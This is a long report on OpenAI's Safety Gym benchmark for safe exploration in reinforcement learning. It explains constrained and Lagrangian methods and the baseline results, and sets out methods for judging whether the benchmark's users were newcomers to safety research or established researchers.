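# Who used Safety Gym: newcomers to AI safety or researchers already working on safe control

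## What Safety Gym is and what it asked researchers to do

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks for testing whether an artificial agent can keep within safety limits while it learns. OpenAI, the American AI company, released it as free software in November 2019, together with a paper by three of its researchers, Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei. Its users may have been mainly machine learning researchers who had never worked on safety, since a ready-made benchmark makes a field easier to enter. They may also have been groups already working on safe learning and control who wanted somewhere to test their methods, or people from AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. If most were newcomers, publishing a benchmark looks like a way to recruit for safety research, but if most came from the established groups, OpenAI mainly gave an existing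 field a common benchmark. No published study seems to have sorted the users in this way.

### Trial and error, and its harms

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. Achiam (2021) describes the standard setup in his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the current situation. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy. The rewards from one run, or episode, add up to the return, and the goal of training is to find the policy π with the highest expected return, J_r(π). In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training alternates between letting the network act and adjusting it so that actions that led to high returns become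 more likely.

An agent that learns by trial and error will try some harmful actions. OpenAI's announcement post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random when training starts, because it has not yet learned what to do, and could hit a person nearby. Safe exploration means avoiding harmful actions during learning as well as after it. A fence around the arm would be enough in this case, but OpenAI argued that simple physical barriers will not always be possible for systems that work under a wider range of conditions.

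Most training takes place in simulators, where unsafe behaviour hurts nobody. The case for measuring safety during training therefore depends on training moving into the real world. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the paper released with Safety Gym, openly forecasts this move because some problems, especially those involving people, will be too hard to simulate well. The evidence since then is mixed at best. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark of the same type, describes simulators that are matching real robots more closely, with policies that sometimes transfer from one to the other. If training stays in simulators, safety limits still matter for the finished policy, but unsafe behaviour during training matters less.

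### A reward to maximise and a cost to keep down

Before 2019 researchers had no agreed way to state the safe exploration problem. Some called an agent safe if it never entered states that a person had labelled unsafe, others if it could always undo its mistakes, others if its returns did not vary much. Ray and colleagues proposed that the field settle on constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while it keeps one or more separately measured costs below set limits. The mathematical model behind it is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which they take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds cost functions c_1, …, c_k and limits d_1, …, d_k to the ordinary model, and the problem becomes:

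maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to k

Here J_ci(π) is the expected total of cost i under policy π, computed the same way as the expected return. A person chooses each limit d_i.

Their main argument comes from engineering, where people make physical systems safe by identifying hazards and keeping the system away from them, which amounts to setting constraints. They also replied to critics from AI alignment, who doubted that hand-written cost functions solve the hard part of the problem.

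The limit usually applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a limit of 25. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, such as a limit that must hold in every state or a cap on the probability of a bad episode, but their own experiments use the average. Researchers in the engineering field of safe control, who design controllers guaranteed to keep a physical system within safe states, usually want more than a limit on the average.

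### Why a limit behaves differently from a fixed fine

The obvious alternative is to keep the reward as the only signal and subtract a penalty from it for each unsafe act. An example with invented numbers shows the problem with this. A robot has one episode to visit as many goals as it can in a cluttered room. It earns 1 point per goal and incurs 1 unit of cost for every step in which it touches clutter. It can drive in three ways. The last three columns give the points that remain after a penalty of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6 per unit of cost.

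| Way of driving | Reward | Cost | Fine 0.1 | Fine 0.2 | Fine 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 60 | 14 | 8 | −16 |
| Careful | 15 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Barely moving | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a fine of 0.1, the robot scores highest by driving fast, which takes it through 60 unsafe steps. With a fine of 0.6, it scores highest by barely moving. A fine of 0.2, or any fine between about 0.14 and 0.52, produces the careful driving the designer wanted, but the designer has no way to know this range before training. The range also changes with the reward. If each goal now earns 2 points, fast driving scores 28 at a fine of 0.2 and careful driving scores 25, so the robot drives fast again. A designer who instead sets a cost limit of 25 gets careful driving in both cases.

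Lagrangian methods find the right fine automatically. They replace the constrained problem with a single expression,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and adjust two things in turn: the policy, to raise L, and the multiplier λ, which acts as the fine and may not fall below zero. After each round λ goes up if the cost exceeded the limit and down if there was room to spare. In the example, let λ start at 0 and move by 0.005 for each unit of cost above or below the limit. The robot first drives fast and overshoots the limit by 35, so λ rises to 0.175. At that fine careful driving scores 10.6 and fast driving 9.5. The robot switches, its cost now equals the limit, and λ stops moving. With 2 points per goal the same procedure takes one round more and ends at 0.35.

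The robot drives unsafely until the multiplier λ is large enough, and in real training λ can also overshoot and oscillate. Achiam points out that the ordinary Lagrangian update is what control engineers call integral control, a correction that builds up from past errors. With Adam Stooke and Pieter Abbeel, he later added the other two terms of a standard PID controller, proportional and derivative, to damp the oscillations.

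Sometimes no fixed penalty works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, an argument for constraints throughout deep learning, give a one-variable example: minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some level ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε). Any penalty weight below 1 on sin(x) drives x to π/2, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 drives it to 0, which gives up far more of the objective than the limit requires. The Lagrangian approach finds the solution, but only when a controller of the kind Achiam describes damps the multiplier. This failure does not carry over to every reinforcement learning problem, because an agent that can switch at random between two behaviours may reach an average in between, but the size of a fixed penalty must still be found by trial and error.

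Tomilin and colleagues ran the best recent test of the difference. They trained agents on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When they subtracted cost from reward, the trained agent stayed within the limit in half of the 24 combinations. With a Lagrangian multiplier, it did so in 96%. It stayed safe by acting cautiously, though, and earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two combinations.

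### The robots, the tasks and the clutter

Each environment in Safety Gym puts one robot in a cluttered space with one task. Point, the simplest robot, moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else. The robot drives to a series of target positions in the Goal task, presses whichever button lights up in Button, and moves a box to a target in Push.

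Ray and colleagues built every combination of robot and task at three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has nothing unsafe and lets researchers check that an agent can learn the task. Level 1 has some unsafe objects, and level 2 has many. That makes 27 environments, 18 with constraints and 9 without.

The unsafe objects differ in how they behave:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through but should not enter.
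- Vases are small blocks that stand for fragile things, which the robot should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid and do not give way.
- Gremlins move about, and the robot has to keep out of their path.
- Buttons count as unsafe when the robot presses the wrong one.

The Goal task uses hazards and vases, Button uses hazards, gremlins and wrong buttons, and Push uses hazards and pillars. The robot senses these objects through a simulated lidar, which gives a separate ring of distance readings for each kind of object.

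At every step, the software reports a cost of 1 if the robot did anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, separately from the reward. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a total cost of 25 means the robot did something unsafe in 2.5% of steps. Safety Gym sets no limit on total cost, because Ray and colleagues thought whoever designs the system should set it. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one safe path. A builder tool lets researchers put together new environments from the same parts.

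In the closing chapter of his thesis, Achiam calls these dangers "crude representations of hazards that arise in robotics". He writes that researchers can use Safety Gym to test whether a learning procedure works as intended, but not to judge whether a system is safe to deploy.

### What to measure

Ray and colleagues asked researchers to report three numbers: the final policy's average return, its average total cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate makes this a test of safe exploration, because two agents may end up equally safe even though one hit far more vases during training. With a cost limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 means that the average cost per episode during training equalled the limit.

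"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, concedes that the cost rate has a flaw. A run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady run, which anyone would prefer. The paper also ranks any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, whatever their returns. Among agents that keep the limit, one beats another by doing better on return or cost rate without doing worse on the other.

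To average results across environments, they divided each number by the corresponding result for a PPO agent trained without regard to cost. A normalised return of 1 therefore equals that agent's return. For cost, they normalised only the amount above the limit. A violation of 0 means that the agent stayed within the limit, and a violation of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as the PPO agent did.

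### The baseline results

Ray and colleagues then ran five existing algorithms on all 18 constrained environments. Two of them, PPO and the related TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), did not use the cost signal. Two more added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and TRPO. The fifth was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others had published in 2017. CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update to keep the policy near the cost limit throughout training. The limit was 25 per episode. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three runs per environment, each using a different random seed.

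| Algorithm | Normalised return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but it exceeded the safety limit by 59% as much as the unconstrained agent did, so it ranked lower. This reversed the finding of the 2017 CPO paper, where CPO had beaten the Lagrangian approach. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors that show up on harder tasks. Achiam was the first author of the CPO paper, so he had little reason to tilt the comparison against it. However, the version they tested left out a learned failure predictor used in 2017, and they warned that their hand-tuning did not show any algorithm at its best.

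Three seeds are too few to estimate a score precisely. When Tomilin and colleagues measured the effect of repeat runs on their own tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a final score was about 40% of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five. Averaging over 18 environments makes the totals in the table more stable, and the gap between violations of 0.593 and 0.018 is too wide to blame on chance. Chance might still explain the difference between the two Lagrangian methods.

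The results in the table left room for further research. The methods that kept to the cost limit earned a quarter to a third of the return of unconstrained agents, and nobody knew how much of the rest a safe agent could recover. Some of it must be out of reach, because cutting through hazards saves time. The averages also hid large differences. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 on the Point robot, 0.153 on level 2 environments, and 0.054 on Doggo, although an unconstrained agent learned to walk Doggo to its goals without much trouble. Ray and colleagues defined success as achieving both a higher return and a lower cost rate with an agent that ends within the limit. They named a subset of six environments for groups with little computing power, and OpenAI released the code for the baseline algorithms.

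A student with a new idea for constrained learning could download the tasks and competing methods in one afternoon. A laboratory that had worked on the problem for ten years could do the same, and had its own reason to, since earlier papers had used different environments, which made their methods hard to compare. The design suits both groups, so we can't tell from it which of them used Safety Gym.

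Researchers still use this target. Tomilin and colleagues use the limit of 25 and include PPO-Lagrangian among their baselines. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports training times on Safety Gym for its own method and two Lagrangian ones. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to stabilize the Lagrange multiplier, and the ordinary and PID versions are special cases of it.

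### A paper without a venue, and an archived repository

Despite the influence of the Safety Gym paper, by Ray and colleagues, there is no sign of a peer-reviewed version. OpenAI hosts the paper as a PDF on its own site, and the first page is marked "Preprint. Under review." OpenAI's publication page lists the date, authors and abstract but no journal or conference. In his 2021 thesis, Achiam describes the CPO and PID work as previously "published" but Safety Gym only as previously "presented".

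A search by title also finds no copy of the Safety Gym paper on arXiv, where most machine learning preprints appear. Tomilin and colleagues nevertheless cite it with an arXiv number, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same number. That number belongs to *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods for learning Atari games from fixed data and has nothing to do with safety. Such errors cause problems for databases that count citations.

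OpenAI no longer maintains the code. The repository's description, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, calls it an archive with "no updates expected". The index dates the last change to April 2023 and lists the permissive MIT licence. In February 2024 it counted 460 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, and 135 forks, or copies for further work. SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai* later counted 591 stars, so people were still finding the project after OpenAI had stopped work on it, though a star doesn't show that anyone ran the software. The companion repository with the baseline algorithms is also archived, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai*. Anyone who installs Safety Gym today must first get mujoco_py running, an old link between Python and the MuJoCo physics simulator, and OpenAI tested the package only on Ubuntu 16.04 and macOS Mojave.

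## How to count newcomers, and what a count can prove

GitHub accounts often carry no real name, so stars cannot show whether the people interested in Safety Gym were new to safety. Papers are more useful because they name their authors, most of whom have a public publication record. Counting from papers takes six steps: collect the papers that cite Safety Gym, pick out those that use or extend it, identify their authors, check what each author had published before the release on 21 November 2019, assign each author to a group, and total the groups. Every step needs a rule, and the choice of rule can change the result more than errors in the data do.

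### Which papers and which authors

A citing paper may mention Safety Gym only once, in a list of related work. A using paper reports experiments run on it, and an extending paper presents a new benchmark built from it. A paper that fits more than one category belongs in the most demanding one, in the order extending, using, citing. Papers that report experiments on the same tasks in a later copy of the suite by someone else need a separate label, since their authors may never have installed OpenAI's version.

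Ratul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MasterSet*, tried a similar sorting. They collected 153,373 papers from 15 machine learning venues and had a language model label the citations. One label marks cited works that served as a comparison in the experiments, supplied a benchmark or dataset, or provided a method that the paper builds on directly. About a quarter of citations received this label. Six researchers then labelled 510 citations by hand, and their agreement was only 0.461 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The model matched the human labels 81.6% of the time, but a model that always answered "no" would be right about 75% of the time. A Safety Gym count can use a narrower test, whether the paper reports a result on a Safety Gym task, and a reader can usually check that in the experiments section.

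Authors fall into groups based on what they had published before Safety Gym's release. Established researchers had published on safe or constrained reinforcement learning, or on safe control. Switchers had published on machine learning but not on safety. New entrants, usually students, had published no research. "Newcomer" covers both switchers and new entrants. A control engineer whose earlier papers had nothing to do with safety or machine learning fits none of these groups and needs a separate category.

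The definitions are hard to apply because someone has to decide whether an old paper was about safety. Most people who work on robot navigation have published something on avoiding collisions. Counting that as safe control would make almost every roboticist an established researcher, but excluding it would class some of the people who know most about keeping robots away from obstacles as newcomers. A workable rule is to count an earlier paper only if it presents safety as the problem to solve, rather than as one requirement among many.

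Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, faced the same difficulty when studying whether natural language processing (NLP) researchers were moving to general machine learning conferences. The study used a language model to identify papers on NLP topics. When the model labeled a paper as NLP, the label was correct 94% of the time for papers from NLP conferences, but 79% of the time for papers from general machine learning conferences. A classifier for safety papers would probably also be least accurate at the border between fields, where the researchers switching fields are.

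The count also depends on how much earlier work makes an author established. The definition above requires one safety paper. Jurgens required at least three NLP papers that made up at least half of an author's output. A similar threshold for safety papers would exclude people who once joined a colleague's project, but also prolific researchers who have worked on safety for years alongside other topics.

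### Three ways to add up

Let N be the number of using and extending papers, and n_p the number of authors of paper p. Let x(a) be 1 if author a is a newcomer and 0 if not. Then:

first-author share = (1/N) Σ_p x(first author of p)

senior-author share = (1/N) Σ_p x(last author of p)

fractional share = (1/N) Σ_p (1/n_p) Σ_(a in p) x(a)

In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and is often a student, while the last author usually leads the laboratory. The first-author share will therefore tend to show more newcomers and fewer established researchers than the senior-author share. Fractional counting splits each paper equally among its authors. All three formulas count papers, so a person with ten papers counts ten times. A count of people instead lists each author once and averages x(a) over the list.

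Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel ran experiments on Safety Gym for *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), so it is a using paper. Adam Stooke, the first author, had already written *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with Pieter Abbeel, on how to train agents faster, and had released *rlpyt*, a library of reinforcement learning code, in September 2019. Neither is about safety, so on this record he is a switcher, though a complete publication list could change that. Joshua Achiam is established because he had published CPO in 2017. Abbeel, the last author, is also established because he had co-written CPO and had published a paper on safe exploration with Teodor Moldovan in 2012.

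For this paper, the newcomer share is 100% by first author, 0% by senior author, and 33% by fractional count. The differences come from the counting method, not from errors in the data. Under a threshold like the one Jurgens used, Abbeel would probably no longer count as established, because most of his work is on other topics in robotics and reinforcement learning. The senior-author share would then rise from 0% to 100%.

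Achiam also helped create Safety Gym, so the benchmark can't have drawn him in. A count of the researchers it attracted should leave out papers by its creators or list them separately.

### Why switchers and new entrants are different

A student who starts a doctorate in 2020 has to choose some topic for a first paper, so choosing safety doesn't show a change of direction. If the student's supervisor has worked on safe control for fifteen years and the paper uses Safety Gym, the benchmark may have changed only the experiment. A researcher who switched fields already had an established line of work elsewhere, so the move to safety needs an explanation.

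Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers use Safety Gym, with 20 established researchers, 20 switchers and 60 new entrants as first authors. Switchers and new entrants together make the first-author newcomer share 80%. But if 45 of the new entrants were students of established safety researchers, only 35 papers have a first author who might have come from outside. A useful count therefore also records the senior author's group for every new entrant.

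Jurgens analyzed established and newer NLP authors separately. For 4,181 established authors, Jurgens compared each person's later papers with their earlier ones. The share going to general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points after 2020. Newer authors had no earlier papers to compare, so Jurgens grouped them by the year they started. The proportion who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5% in 2019 to 21% in 2024, and Jurgens reports that this trend remained after allowing for where the students' advisers preferred to publish. For Safety Gym, comparing each person's earlier and later papers would show whether switchers gave more of their work to safety after 2019, which a single newcomer share cannot show.

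Some people fit two categories. Their laboratory may work on both machine learning and safe control, or they may have an alignment motive and a long record in constrained reinforcement learning. Career record, home field and motive therefore need separate labels, and the results should show the overlaps. Stooke and colleagues cite hazards such as wear and tear on a robot as motivation and do not appeal to advanced AI, so by stated aim their paper is not alignment-motivated. Yet Stooke and Achiam both list OpenAI as an affiliation alongside Berkeley, and people disagree about whether OpenAI is a group founded for alignment. A report should give the total both with and without such cases.

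### Where the databases fail

A count of the papers citing Safety Gym would probably start with Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, a free database that opened in 2022, but these sources do not hold the same papers. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020), in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*, looked for citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006. Of the roughly 3.07 million citations found in any source, Google Scholar found 88%, Microsoft Academic 60%, and COCI, an open index, 28%. The study did not test Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex, but both took in data from Microsoft Academic, so its 60% gives only a rough idea of their initial coverage. Google Scholar has the best coverage but does not share its database, which makes a large count laborious.

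Safety Gym is also hard to look up because it has no DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for a document, and some papers cite it under the arXiv number of an unrelated work. A database then has to match references by title and author, and small differences can produce several records for the same paper. The papers that cite Safety Gym can lack a DOI too. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)*, extracted more than 510,000 citations from about 60,000 computer science papers without DOIs. Crossref and OpenCitations, two widely used sources of citation data, do not report those citations.

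OpenAlex drops a reference if it has no record of the cited document, whereas Web of Science and Scopus keep a secondary entry (Borrego and Urbano, 2025, *OpenAlex*). For one set of 16.8 million recent publications, Borrego and Urbano give totals of 586 million references in OpenAlex and 725 million in Web of Science. Culbert, Hobert and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, still judged OpenAlex equal to the commercial databases for references within a core set of publications similar to those the commercial databases cover, but a PDF on a company's website falls outside that set.

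Duplicate records distort the counts for some papers more than others. *A new methodology for comparing Google Scholar and Scopus* (2015) found strict duplicates in only 0.2% to 0.3% of Google Scholar records, and they hardly affected citation counts. *A two-sided academic landscape* (2016) found 164 stray records of Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication. Together they held 3,714 possible citations, about 5% of the total, while the main record held 69,738. The study concludes that duplicates matter mainly for highly cited works that exist in many versions. A DOI doesn't always prevent the problem. Borrego and Urbano found one *Nature* article under two OpenAlex records, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729, so anyone who used the smaller record would miss most of the citing papers.

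Some of these errors bias the count because they affect some groups of users more than others. IEEE, the engineering society that publishes much of the research in control and robotics, had not opened its reference lists when Martín-Martín and colleagues wrote. An index built on open references would therefore have missed users from control more often than users from machine learning, and overstated the share of newcomers. *Systemic Gendered Citation Imbalance in Computer Science* (2026) reports that OpenAlex often lacks or mixes up the names of computer science conferences and journals, so a researcher cannot safely use them to tell control from machine learning.

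An author whose only early safety paper is listed under the wrong year can be counted as a newcomer, because the classification depends on a single cut-off date. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) compared 463 papers in two databases and found different publication years for 162 of them, or 35%. One protection is to move the cut-off and check whether the result holds. Jurgens tried cut-off years from 2017 to 2022 and found the shift towards general machine learning conferences every time.

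### When a database confuses people

Names cause the most serious errors, since the method depends on each author's past work. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex and its competitor Dimensions with records that 30 institutions keep on their own staff. OpenAlex split the work of 35.1% of the matched researchers across more than one author profile, compared with 19.6% for Dimensions. In a second test, among authors whose Dimensions record exactly matched a list they maintain themselves, OpenAlex credited 39.2% with too many publications. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, so the comparison between the two products deserves some caution. The study also covers only journal articles, mostly from institutions in English-speaking countries, while Safety Gym's users often publish at conferences.

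The two kinds of error push the newcomer share in opposite directions. If a database splits an established researcher in two, the profile attached to the Safety Gym paper may have no earlier publications, and the researcher looks like a new entrant. If a database merges a student with an older namesake, the student acquires a past and may look like a switcher or an established researcher. When s is the true newcomer share, k the chance that an established researcher looks new, and m the chance that a newcomer looks established, the count will give on average:

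observed share = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)k

Suppose the true newcomer share (s) is 40%, 20% of experienced researchers are miscounted as newcomers (k), and 5% of newcomers are miscounted as experienced (m). The observed newcomer share is then 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.50. Someone who checks a random sample of authors against their CVs can estimate k and m, then recover the true share as (0.50 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.40. Porter's 35.1% is not an estimate of k, because a split profile makes an experienced researcher look new only when the early safety papers are on the other profile.

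These errors vary with the author's name. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) describes an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, more than one person could have written. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) finds both merged and split profiles among Chinese names and warns that the errors most affect scholars from language groups in which many people share a name. A comparison between Chinese and American users of Safety Gym could therefore show a difference caused only by errors in the database.

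Careful cleaning helps a great deal. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, combined several identifiers and then inspected authors with the same name. The remaining split profiles could have changed at most 0.15% of the links in its network. A missing first paper matters more than a missing link in a large network, but few enough papers use Safety Gym that someone could check every author by hand.

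### Citations or coauthors

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, prefer coauthorship to citations as a measure of who belongs to a research community. They argue that coauthors engage fully with each other's research, whereas a citation is a noisy, one-way sign of influence. They studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In their coauthorship network, 83.1% of links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Of the pairs with one researcher from each field, 16.9% were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

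Their objection to citations applies to Safety Gym, where a passing mention is weak evidence about the person who wrote it. In the worked example, coauthorship also provides information that a citation count would not. Stooke and Abbeel had published together in 2018, so the connection that led Stooke to a safety paper may be older than the benchmark.

Coauthorship alone would miss the people who matter most to the question. Since Safety Gym is free software, a laboratory can publish results on it without writing a paper with anyone at OpenAI or in safe control. A coauthorship network would show this laboratory as disconnected, and the more independently its members had come to safety, the further they would seem from the safety community.

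How Roytburg and Miller built their network makes this worse. They dropped everyone with only one paper in their collection, which cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564, and they acknowledge that their conclusions may represent newcomers less well. None of their 12 conferences is devoted to control or robotics, and the collection starts in 2020, so it cannot show who had worked on safety before then. They name safe exploration as a founding problem of AI safety, but the safety keywords they print include neither it nor constrained reinforcement learning. The printed list is shorter than the 114 keywords they say they used, so the missing terms may have been in the full set. These choices suit a study of how safety and ethics researchers collaborate, but they would remove many of the people who should be included in a count of Safety Gym users.

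The two measures work better in sequence. The first identifies users as people who ran experiments on Safety Gym, and the second separates newcomers who wrote with an established safety researcher from those who did not. The latter group is more interesting because its members had no obvious colleague to bring them into the field.

### From who came to why they came

Even a perfect count would describe who used Safety Gym without showing that it attracted them. Machine learning has grown so fast that most people in most of its topics are recent arrivals: NeurIPS, one of its main conferences, accepted 207 papers in 2005 and 5,803 in 2025, according to Ratul and colleagues. If the number of authors in a topic grows by a fraction g each year and a fraction q of the existing authors leave, then after T years the share who have arrived since the start is:

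1 − ((1 − q) / (1 + g))^T

If a field grew by 25% a year and lost 10% of its authors each year, both invented rates, 73% of its authors would be new after four years. With no growth, 34% would still be new. So even if 70% of Safety Gym's users were newcomers, the field might have had the same share of newcomers without it.

A difference-in-differences design deals with this by comparing changes. It takes a second topic in reinforcement learning that received no major benchmark at the time and subtracts that topic's change from the change in constrained reinforcement learning:

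effect = (S_after − S_before) − (C_after − C_before)

S is the newcomer share in constrained reinforcement learning, and C is the newcomer share in the comparison topic. For each topic and period, "newcomer" should mean an author with no paper on that topic before the period began. The fixed date of 21 November 2019 doesn't work here because nobody who published on safety before then could count as a newcomer. The figures below are invented.

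| Topic | Three years before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Comparison topic | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

The estimated effect is 25 − 15 = 10 percentage points, although the raw increase was 25. Shares can also hide an effect, because a good benchmark may lead established groups to publish more too, so it helps to repeat the calculation with numbers of people. For example, switchers into constrained reinforcement learning might triple from 40 to 120 while switchers into the comparison topic double from 50 to 100. Doubling would have given 80, so the other 40 could be due to Safety Gym or to something else that happened around the same time.

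The design assumes that the two topics would have changed in parallel if OpenAI had released nothing. That may not hold, because CPO came out two years before the benchmark and interest in constrained problems may already have been rising. Data from before the release can show whether it was. Suppose constrained reinforcement learning had already gained 6 points on the comparison topic over the previous three years. If that trend would have continued anyway, only 4 of the 10 points are left to attribute to the release.

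Conference growth cancels out if papers on both topics appear at the same conferences, but some safe reinforcement learning papers appear at control conferences, which grow at their own rates. Student turnover can also differ between topics. Of the 5,403 authors whom Jurgens first identified as established in NLP, 23% published no further NLP paper in the study's conferences and journals from 2021 on. A topic with many students will replace its members faster than one with few, regardless of its benchmarks.

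The effect of OpenAI's prominence is harder to separate from the effect of Safety Gym, because OpenAI released the benchmark. Researchers may have entered the field because the tasks were useful, or because a famous company had called the problem important. Generalisation in reinforcement learning would be a useful second comparison, because OpenAI released Procgen, a benchmark for that topic, in December 2019. If both topics gained newcomers at the same rate, OpenAI's name or the existence of any shared benchmark would explain the gain as well as anything particular to Safety Gym.

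Switchers can also move directly between the topics being compared. If ten people leave the comparison topic for constrained reinforcement learning, one number rises by ten and the other falls by ten, so the formula gives a difference of 20. Using several comparison topics reduces that risk. It also makes it possible to judge how unusual the result is, which a single pair of topics doesn't allow, no matter how many authors it includes. With 20 comparison topics, constrained reinforcement learning would rank first by chance about one time in 21.

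A simpler check is to count the people who first published on safety after Safety Gym's release and whose first safety paper mentions it. This gives a rough upper limit on how many people the benchmark could plausibly have recruited, since newcomers whose first safety paper doesn't mention it are unlikely to have come because of it. Many of the people counted would have come anyway.

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison for Safety Gym. A count alone would take less work. Checking by hand every author in a random sample of about 100 papers that used Safety Gym would give the share of first authors who were newcomers to within about 10 percentage points. The papers and laboratories in the following sections were chosen rather than randomly sampled, so they can show that people of a certain kind used Safety Gym and how they came to it, but not what share of its users those people made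 up.

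## What citation counts, venues and literature studies show

No published study classifies the people who cite Safety Gym by field, career record or motive. The available evidence is about papers, and most of it covers safe reinforcement learning as a whole, not just research on Safety Gym. It is useful mainly for showing how much work existed before November 2019 and where researchers published it.

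### Citation counts

The clearest record is for safe-control-gym, a benchmark that roboticists at the University of Toronto built to compare control methods with reinforcement learning. OpenAlex lists 45 citations for it in a record updated in March 2026.

| Year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 4 |

The number of papers citing Safety Gym rose every year up to 2025. One person could still read them all and sort their authors by hand, though nobody seems to have done so.

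A search found no yearly citation counts with a stated date and database for either Safety Gym or *Safety Gymnasium*, the 2023 NeurIPS paper on a successor suite. Google Scholar gives current totals, but they would not be comparable with the 45 from OpenAlex. Even a good yearly series for Safety Gym would be hard to interpret after 2023, because researchers who use the newer suite may cite it, the original, or both. A fall in Safety Gym's citations could therefore mean only that its users had moved to maintained software, and adding the two counts would count many papers twice.

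The best dated evidence of Safety Gym's standing comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which collected 383 papers on AI safety and recorded their Google Scholar citation counts on 27 January 2024. It used the counts to pick two representative papers for each of eight types of risk, and the Safety Gym paper by Ray and colleagues is one of the two for unsafe exploration. Four years after its release, the paper was therefore among the most cited on its topic in that collection, although it seems never to have passed peer review. The ranking does not include the paper's citation count or identify who cited it.

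### Growth before and after the release

The GitHub user chauncygu (2022) keeps a public list of safe reinforcement learning papers, *Safe-Reinforcement-Learning-Baselines*, with a venue and year for most entries. The curator is probably Shangding Gu, who wrote a doctoral thesis on safe reinforcement learning in robotics at the Technical University of Munich and is the first author of the review that chauncygu asks users of the list to cite. The list began in February 2022 and last changed on 16 April 2025, and anyone can propose a paper. Its section on single-agent methods has 177 entries. The counts below were made for this report.

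| Year | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1994–2015 | 23 |
| 2016 | 8 |
| 2017 | 4 |
| 2018 | 21 |
| 2019 | 18 |
| 2020 | 20 |
| 2021 | 32 |
| 2022 | 32 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 1 |

A few entries repeat a paper or have the wrong year. One paper dated NeurIPS 2018 links to the 2017 proceedings. Two journal papers have no year and are counted with the entries next to them on the list. The fall from 32 entries to 7 after 2022 is probably because the curator had less time, since nothing else suggests that the field shrank by three quarters in a year.

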